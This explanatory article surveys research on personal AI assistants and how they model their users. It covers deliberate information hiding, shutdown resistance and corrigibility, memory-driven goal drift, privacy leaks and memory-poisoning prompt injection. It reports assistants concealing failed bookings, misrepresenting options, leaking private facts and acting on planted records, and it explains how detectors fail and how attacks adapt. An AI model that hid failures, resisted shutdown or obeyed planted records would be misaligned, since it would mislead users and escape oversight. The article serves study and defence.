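The most innocent reason for an assistant to hide information from the user is to pass on what it knows. An assistant that can't speak to the user might remove incompatible versions from a list of software so that the user picks one that works. This reason disappears if the assistant can explain which versions are compatible.

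The assistant might also misrepresent an option to learn what the user prefers. In an example about booking computers, the assistant disguises one of two similar machines as a different type to see which type the user picks. A travel assistant could do the same by listing a flight that does not exist. The assistant would have no reason to do this if the user could state the preference, but Emmons and colleagues point out that asking about everything would be a burden.

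Finally, the assistant might simplify a decision to prevent mistakes. Suppose one option is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual lists the exact values, while a summary only identifies the better option. A Boltzmann-rational user with β = 1 gets 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because a user who has read the manual often chooses wrongly between 1 and 0. The gain here is tiny, and an assistant that withholds details for this reason also makes it harder for the user to notice the assistant's errors.

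The theory also has an encouraging side. In another of their examples, an assistant installs software on a machine that keeps no log, and the installation fails half the time. The assistant's best plan is to switch logging back on so that the user finds out about any failure. Training on user ratings can lead to the opposite behaviour, since the models that Williams and colleagues trained this way learned to hide failed bookings.

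### The case against modelling people

If a wrong model of a person is so hard to correct, developers could try to avoid modeling people at all. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant urged researchers to put more effort into powerful AI systems that do not model people. They meant systems with general intelligence, and they gave four reasons.

The first concerns checking the system's work. Suppose an AI system designs a city's transport network and people inspect the plan. A plan that looks good is probably good if the system models only transport, but if it also models what people approve of, the plan may look good because the system optimised it to look good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, which makes a high mark weaker evidence that the student knows the subject.

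Bugs are also more dangerous in a system that accurately models people. A sign error in a puzzle-solving program wastes electricity, but the same error in one that models what people value could bring about what they most want to avoid. A good psychological model makes it easier to manipulate people or exploit their oversights. And if a system contains an accurate account of someone's values, others can threaten those values to influence the system.

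The other two reasons are more speculative. A detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer. Because people pursue goals, a system built to predict them might also develop parts that pursue goals of their own, though Kumar and Garrabrant think this adds only a little risk.

They also list difficulties with a system that knows nothing about what people want. It is unclear how to put such a system to good use. Most tasks reveal something about people anyway, as a transport network does. Written specifications tend to leave out things people care about. Some abilities may also be easiest to achieve by imitating human thought.

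Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, considers these difficulties close to decisive. A useful system has to pick out the behaviour people want from a vast number of possibilities, which takes a lot of information about people. Shah argues that methods that seem to avoid human models mostly make a system safe and do little to make it useful. A developer who gave up that much performance would lose to competitors unless the whole world coordinated or one developer was far ahead. Avoiding human models would also rule out close human supervision of how a system reasons, since the system would learn about people from the feedback. A very capable system that started out ignorant of people could also learn about them quickly if its goals gave it a reason to.

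In a 2021 conversation with Shah, Garrabrant gave a reason he had come to see as stronger. An overseer may be able to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but if it is thinking about people, it is much harder to tell whether it is trying to help or manipulate them. Shah agreed that this is harder but was more optimistic about oversight. He also supported steering AI towards tasks such as physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

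### What carries over to a personal assistant

Shah's point about usefulness shows that an assistant needs some model of its user, because it could not do its job if it knew nothing about them. The point does not determine how detailed the model should be or which parts of the assistant should have access to it.

The argument about checking applies fully here, because the user who judges the assistant's work is also the person it has modelled. The remedy is to check facts that do not depend on the user's impression, such as whether the booking exists and what it cost. A separate program without access to the user model could do this. The world model that predicts how the airline's website behaves does not need information about the user either.

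Garrabrant's point about oversight also applies, because a reminder timed for when the user is most receptive may be considerate or manipulative, and the assistant's records could look the same in both cases. The danger from bugs depends on what the assistant can do. An assistant that can only draft messages has few ways to cause harm with what it knows about its user. The worry about simulated people hardly applies to a list of travel preferences, but it would matter more for a personal world model detailed enough to reproduce someone's reactions. This is another reason to limit such a model to what one kind of help requires, as Ding and colleagues propose.

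### Designs that rely less on inferred goals

A developer can use goal inference to suggest actions and have something else determine whether the assistant may carry them out. The designs differ in what happens when the user says "stop".

| Design | Effect of "stop" | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred goal | Changes the assistant's belief about the goal | The list of goals and the model of the user's mistakes |
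| Instructions | Ends the action | Recognising the instruction |
| Predicted approval | Ends the action if the assistant predicts that the user would object to its continuing | The prediction, and the user's judgement |
| Fixed limits | Makes a separate program cut off the assistant's access | The program, and the absence of a way around it |

An assistant that follows instructions gives up a little value when its own judgement is good. In the example with a probability of 0.98, waiting for the user's decision instead of acting reduces the value by 0.11. This small loss protects the user from the assistant's overconfidence, which can do far more harm, as it does when the assistant makes rebookings the user didn't ask for.

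An assistant must still interpret instructions, and its inferences about the user can affect how it does so. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes a scene in which a user repeatedly refuses to write a report for a manager. The assistant has concluded that the user cares about the job, so it interprets the refusals and the user's continued conversation with it as a preference for finishing the report before resting. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens. A developer can guard against it by giving a few commands, above all "stop", a fixed meaning that no inference can change.

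An assistant guided by predicted approval predicts whether the user would agree to an action if they considered it now. This rules out many bad actions, including ignoring a stop command, without a theory of what is good for the user. But it still relies on a model of a human, and Kumar and Garrabrant use a very accurate predictor of yes-or-no approval as their example of a proxy that can diverge from what people want. The risk grows with the number of options. An assistant that picks the plan with the highest predicted approval out of a hundred will tend to pick one whose approval it has overestimated, or one that looks better than it is, so predicted approval is safer for rejecting plans than for choosing the best one.

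Fixed limits do not depend on the assistant's view of the user. When Carey adds a hard-coded shutdown command to the earlier example, the person can order the safe alternative and shut the system down if it disobeys. The average result rises from below zero to 0.9. But a faulty system may avoid the situation in which the command works. A large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when nothing is wrong. Another approach, called indifference, gives the system exactly the reward it would lose by shutting down. In Carey's example, this works only if the system loses some reward by avoiding that situation. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a related approach, in which the system behaves as if nobody will ever shut it down and so has no reason to prevent it.

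*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that this difficulty is general. A system that maximises a single reward, whatever that reward is, cannot meet all five standard criteria for accepting correction in every problem that includes a shutdown action and a way to tamper with the reward. The paper instead proposes ranking several separate rewards, so that the safety goals are hard constraints that must be met before the task reward counts.

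Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for developers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is full of errors. This is fairly easy to approximate for a personal assistant, because it acts through accounts that other companies run. If an airline requires a code from the user's phone before it changes a ticket, an assistant that cannot read the phone cannot make the change on its own, even if it is wrong about what the user wants. This limit doesn't improve the assistant's suggestions, so it complements goal inference but cannot replace it.

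### Goals that shift through memory

Developers test an assistant before they release it, but its memory store keeps changing afterwards. Herd (2025) argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that these changes can alter what the system in effect pursues. Most of what an agent learns, such as where to file a report, only helps it do its job, but some beliefs change how it applies its goals. Herd's example is an agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people. If it concludes that some animals or AI systems count as people and stores that conclusion, it behaves differently even though its training has not changed.

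Herd expects memory to spread because it is useful, and doubts that developers can neatly separate harmful learning from useful learning. An agent that reflects on its own values might also make them more consistent over time, with results that are hard to predict. When Herd wrote the essay in April 2025, the evidence consisted of anecdotes, such as reports of chatbots claiming to be self-aware and to want to survive. Herd had not checked these anecdotes in depth and called for experiments.

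In an assistance game, memory changes the assistant's estimate of the goal but not its objective. An assistant built on a language model lacks this clear division because its instructions, records and notes on the user all reach the model as text. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of drift that can result. Repeated summarising can distort a preference, for instance by making it stronger. An agent can turn a clumsy workaround into a fixed routine. Biases that build up in memory can pull its behaviour away from its original instructions. The paper proposes measuring the first kind by converting the current memory and a trusted reference record into lists of numbers and comparing them. This may miss short but important changes, such as from "book late flights" to "never book late flights", because most of the words stay the same.

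Experiments have begun to test parts of the argument. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored preferences such as thrift, impatience or tolerance of risk, then gave agents tasks to which those preferences did not apply. The details of the agents' actions got worse between 38 and 83 per cent of the time across eight models, compared with 5 to 12 per cent when the stored memories were neutral. A personal assistant that remembers a remark about saving money on groceries might, for example, set a lower price limit for a client's hotel. Neither warnings in the prompt nor filters for relevance fully solved the problem. The researchers refined their 105 scenarios step by step to put agents under stress, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

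*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested whether agents keep to an assigned goal. In a stock-trading simulation, recent models told to maximise a fund's profits mostly did so, even under pressure to do something else. But when they took over from weaker agents that had already drifted from that goal, they often adopted the drift. Personal assistants face a similar situation whenever a developer replaces the underlying model, because the new model starts with the records the old one wrote.

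There is much less evidence on how fast drift builds up. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites simulations in which behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions. Someone who uses an assistant 20 times a day would reach that number in about seven weeks. The survey treats the figure as an order of magnitude, because real interactions may vary much more or less than simulated ones. None of these studies followed the goals of a real person's assistant over months of use.

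To correct drift, a user or developer first has to find its source. *DriftGuard* (2026) compares how an agent behaves when a given memory is active and when it is neutralised. It checks whether the agent's next action changes (the tool it uses, the details it enters or the order of its steps) and whether a security violation or task failure disappears. In the flight example, if the assistant stops ignoring the user's objections once the note "always takes early flights" is gone, the note probably caused the problem. This comparison works less well when many records each contribute a little, because removing any one of them may change nothing.

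## Leaks of personal information and tampering with memory

An assistant's memory can drift even when no outsider is involved. But a personal assistant also writes to other people and reads what they send, so it can leak information about the user to the wrong person, and outside material can enter its memory and change what it does.

### When a health fact may be shared

Suppose the user in the flight example takes medication for high blood pressure and has a check-up at 8:00 on Friday. The user lands at 22:00 the night before and would rather go later. The assistant writes to the doctor's office to move the appointment and to the user's employer to say that the user will start late on Friday. The medication may be relevant to the doctor's office, but the assistant should not mention it to the employer.

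Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which the General User Model's Audit module applies, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the setting in which the information was shared. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) lists what defines a flow: the type of information, its subject, the sender, the recipient and the "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which the information moves. The two messages here differ only in recipient and terms. Patients tell doctors about their medication in confidence and for treatment, while a manager only needs to know when the user will arrive. A filter that sorted facts into private and harmless would get one of the messages wrong, because it would treat the same fact the same way in both. If the user were asking the employer for shorter hours on medical grounds, that fact might belong in the message.

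### What assistants with memory give away

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) turned this theory into a test in *CIMemories*. They invented ten people with about 147 recorded facts each, on subjects such as health, money and legal trouble. Each person had about 46 tasks, such as negotiating a lease with a landlord, and for each task a model received all the facts about that person. GPT-5 labelled the facts as necessary or inappropriate for each task from the viewpoint of three people with different attitudes to privacy. The researchers used only the labels on which all three agreed. On average, about 7 facts were necessary for a task and about 84 were inappropriate.

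In the table, the violation rate is the share of facts that a model revealed at least once in a task where they were inappropriate, across five attempts at each task. Completeness is the share of necessary facts that the model included.

| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
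| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

GPT-4o leaked the least but left out more than half of what the recipients needed. Some leaks were serious. One message gave a human resources department a divorce case number, and another told a financial aid office about a higher dose of blood pressure medication. GPT-5 was better at choosing the right subject than the right details. It gave the financial aid office most of the financial facts the office needed, but also some the office didn't need.

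A fact counts as leaked if the model wrongly reveals it even once, so the violation rate grows with use. For GPT-5, the rate was 0.1 per cent after one task, 9.6 per cent after 40 tasks, and 25.1 per cent when the model attempted each task five times. If a fact has a 2 per cent chance of appearing in each of 40 independent messages, it has a 55 per cent chance of appearing in at least one. Leaks also rose steadily as the researchers added inappropriate facts to the memory, while completeness stayed the same.

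Stricter privacy instructions made GPT-5 leak less but also leave out more of the necessary facts. Reasoning before writing worked better, reducing leaks with almost no loss of completeness in a comparison of two versions of a Qwen model. All these models are now old, and the test gave them the whole memory, whereas a product may retrieve only a few records.

Other tests also find frequent leaks. *PrivacyBench* (2025) reports that personalised assistants without explicit safeguards leaked secrets in 15.8 per cent of conversations. *CI-Work*, by Fu, Qin and colleagues, simulated office work and measured violation rates between 15.8 and 50.9 per cent. Training may be part of the cause. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that a model fine-tuned to be helpful may volunteer irrelevant private details, for example by mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

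*FORGETMENOT*, by Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), provides the most direct evidence on consumer products. In June and July 2026, they gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika 83 personal details about each of two invented people. Gemini could also send e-mail on its own, and in 31.9 per cent of tests its e-mail contained the stored detail being tested, although nobody had mentioned it in that conversation. Of the 83 details, 59 leaked at least once, including an immigration status and a miscarriage. The prompts were meant to draw out particular details, so leaks are probably less common in ordinary use.

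### Sensitive facts that nobody stated

An assistant can also reveal something that its user never told it. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who notes the date of an appointment in one session and mentions a booking code in another. Later, the user finds a public directory that lists the code as a counselling programme at a clinic. Each record is harmless alone, but together they show that the user will attend counselling there on that date. A check on each observation as it arrives, like the General User Model's Audit module, could let all three records through.

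Yang and colleagues built 288 cases of this kind. Each ends with an ordinary task that does not require the sensitive connection, such as asking a letting agency to change a payment date. The model also had instructions not to volunteer private facts. When Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, was tested with each of six memory systems, its answers revealed the full connection in 5.9 to 13.9 per cent of cases. When it had the full history instead, its answers did so in 22.9 per cent.

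Disclosure rose for all six memory systems when the model received the entire memory store, so their lower rates came partly from searches that missed records and not necessarily from better judgement. Memory systems also caused some leaks. In 15 of the 40 cases where A-Mem led to a disclosure, the model disclosed nothing when given the full history.

The researchers tested several protections. The table gives the results for A-Mem.

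| Protection | Cases disclosed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 20% |
| Stronger privacy instructions | 13.2% | 20% |
| Removing names and codes that link records | 5.6% | 19% |
| Fetching only one record | 0% | 13% |
| Masking personal details | 0% | 5% |
| A second model that edits the answer | 0% | 28% |

Removing the links reduced disclosure even when the service, place and date all remained visible, but refusals roughly doubled. It therefore matters which records an assistant can connect as well as which it keeps. Editing the answer looks best, partly because some tasks counted as complete only if the answer left out unrelated personal details. Completion did not improve in the same way on tasks judged by content alone. The editing model was also told what each task permitted, which a real assistant would have to work out for itself.

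### How a planted record outlives the attack

The language model behind an assistant reads the user's request, e-mails and web pages as one stretch of text, and it cannot reliably separate the user's instructions from material it is only supposed to read. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in such material, and the assistant follows them as if they came from the user.

If an assistant has no memory, the hidden instructions stop working once they leave the context window. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attacker needs only one successful write when the assistant does have memory. Weeks later, when the user makes a normal request, the search returns the planted record and the assistant treats it as trusted information. The attacker is not involved in that session, and the user may have deleted the original message long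 before.

Tampering with memory can cause a leak even if the planted record contains no instruction. Suppose a forged e-mail says that the client from the flight example has a new address, and the assistant stores it as a contact detail. A month later, the user asks the assistant to send the client a contract, and it goes to a stranger.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured separately how often planted records were stored, fetched and acted on. When models controlled their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored planted records about the user's preferences or beliefs in 99.8 per cent of tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 64.2 per cent. For records meant to change an agent's actions, the figures were 91.5 and 6.5 per cent. A memory manager fetched planted records for 90 to 98 per cent of later requests on a related subject but only 3 to 18 per cent of unrelated ones,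 so a record can go unnoticed for a long time. Agents with a planted record in their context window acted on it in 60 to 89 per cent of related tasks, depending on the model.

The researchers also took 25 attacks that had worked in the laboratory and tried them on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the planted record 24 times, and Kimi stored it 22 times. This shows that the weakness exists in real products, but it doesn't show how often a new attack would succeed.

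Agents that use memory more freely are easier to poison. Dash and colleagues compared two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, running on the same language model. OpenClaw stored planted records in 34 per cent of tests and Hermes in 67 per cent. Hermes also loads its memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when it runs a search. Overall, about 5 per cent of attacks on OpenClaw and 43 per cent of those on Hermes affected a later session.

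Confirmed harm to users of personal assistants is harder to find. Dash and colleagues cite security researchers' reports of memory poisoning in Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. A news report from June 2026 describes hackers who took over Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI support chatbot into granting access. The chatbot was a consumer product, but it was a support service rather than a personal assistant, and nothing suggests that the attack relied on a planted memory.

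### An e-mail and calendar assistant under attack

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (July 2026) tested memory poisoning in a simulated office assistant that handles e-mail and calendar invitations. They built five versions with different memory systems. Most stored facts, summaries or whole messages, while one, ExpeL, stored plans that had worked before. Each version ran on four language models, including GPT-5.4-mini and the much older Llama 3.1 8B. The assistant first processed five days of invented office messages, then received a malicious e-mail or invitation, followed by a harmless request from its user. They repeated each of the 16 scenarios five times.

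The assistants stored about 98 per cent of the planted records and acted on them in about 60 per cent of tests. The attacks often succeeded because these systems keep almost everything they receive. ExpeL was the least vulnerable, acting on planted records in 28 to 63 per cent of tests depending on the model, apparently because it treats its memories as past examples rather than established facts. But it was far more vulnerable than most of the others to an ordinary prompt injection, which it followed in 92 per cent of tests and they almost always resisted.

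Prompt-injection detectors gave little protection against planted memories. One found none of them. Another caught 85 per cent of those phrased as orders but only 6 per cent of those phrased as polite requests or statements of fact. Planted statements of fact are hard to detect because a false one, such as a wrong address for a colleague, looks just like a true one.

Torres and colleagues' own defence checks records before saving them and again when the assistant fetches them. In its strictest form, a language model scores each new record on seven points, including its source, its potential for harm and its consistency with other records. A second model then checks for signs that an attacker has manipulated the first. This reduced the share of planted records that got into memory to an average of 15 per cent with three of the language models, but with Llama 77 per cent still got in. Adding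 the check at retrieval cut the share of attacks that changed the assistant's behaviour to below 12 per cent for the three models and to 20 per cent for Llama.

The measured loss of usefulness was small. In the affected configurations with A-Mem, a score for how closely answers matched the correct ones fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the test covered only one invented working week, and the simulated attackers did not know about the defence. Such knowledge can make a defence much less effective. Pulipaka and colleagues found that carefully optimised warnings reduced the share of planted records that Kimi K2.6 stored to 6.2 per cent, but attacks adapted to the warnings raised it to 64.6 per cent. For GPT-5.5, the share rose from 1.2 to 15.2 per cent.

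### What the defences cost

An assistant could avoid poisoning by ignoring everything strangers send, but it would then miss an airline's notice that the user's flight has been rescheduled. Its defences have to let it use outside information without trusting all of it.

One approach is to record where each memory came from. This should help, because *MemPoison* (2026) found that planted records corrupt answers more often when they arrive through tools or other agents than through user input. But *Utility Under Attack* (2026) points out that a source label identifies the channel, not whether the content is true. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), a false claim from the web always misled a small coding assistant without source labels and never misled the version with them. When the same claim arrived through a trusted tool, it always misled the labelled version too, unless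 the original source's label stayed attached. The labelled version also rejected a true correction from a low-trust source and gave a wrong answer where the unlabelled version was right. An assistant could reject the airline's notice in the same way.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) explains that labels can also get lost when a model paraphrases and combines texts, which is what consolidation does. Treating everything derived from outside text as untrusted would be safer but could block much useful work. According to *AgentKernel* (2026), labelling whole sessions has the same drawback, while labelling single records is practical but can fail if an attacker makes it unclear which source supports which record.

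A second approach lets untrusted records inform the assistant but not trigger actions. *MemLineage* (2026) keeps the source label attached to a record across sessions and checks it before the agent acts. In *PerMIT* (2026), an untrusted record becomes trusted only after the user has seen and confirmed it. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) describes a defence that left performance on legitimate tasks unchanged, but users had to confirm actions supported only by outside information. Confirmation requests take up the user's attention, and a user tired of approving them may confirm a false record without reading it.

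Narrow permissions limit the damage when the other defences fail. AgentKernel, for instance, enforces a fixed list of permitted operations even if a record carries the wrong label. An assistant that needs approval to write to a new address could not send the contract to the stranger unnoticed, but the user would also have to approve every genuine new contact.

*SuperLocalMemory* (2026) keeps the memory store on the user's own machine, which protects it from a break-in at the provider. This does not stop the assistant from putting a private fact in an e-mail it sends or storing a false one from an e-mail it reads. If the language model runs on a company's servers, every record the assistant fetches still leaves the machine.

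### What users can see and delete

Jarin and colleagues also compared the five products' memory pages with what the assistants revealed when asked about each detail. On average, the assistants had kept about 21 per cent of the details the researchers disclosed without listing them on these pages. ChatGPT had kept at least 67 of the 83 details, but its page listed only 33. Gemini's and Copilot's pages listed none, although the assistants had kept about a third or more.

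The researchers then deleted the chat histories and stored memories, waited 48 hours and asked again. ChatGPT still gave the deleted detail in 26.7 per cent of answers to direct questions, Copilot in 23.8 per cent and Replika in 13.4 per cent. Claude did so in 0.6 per cent and Gemini in none, though both revealed some details in other tests. These results come from free accounts and only two invented people, and some deletions may take longer than two days. But a user who checked the memory page could not tell that the information was still there. Deletion also cannot take back messages the assistant has already sent.

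### Legal rights over inferred profiles

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights to access, correct and erase their personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identifiable person. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017, in a case about exam scripts, that personal data can include opinions and assessments. An assistant's guess that its user is short of money should therefore count as personal data, even if it is wrong. The right to erasure has conditions and exceptions, but it does not exclude data merely because a company inferred it.

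The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) explicitly includes inferences used to build a profile of someone in its definition of personal information. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that businesses must generally disclose these inferences on request. The right to deletion is narrower because it covers information that a business has collected from the consumer, so it is less clear whether a business must delete its own inferences.

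How these rights apply to an AI assistant's memory is still debated. Jarin and colleagues recommend that regulators apply both laws' access and deletion rights to it. Companies would have to disclose everything about a user that can influence the assistant's later behaviour, and a deletion would count only if the assistant could no longer retrieve or use the information. Under this disclosure requirement, a memory page that lists 33 of 67 stored details would not satisfy an access request.
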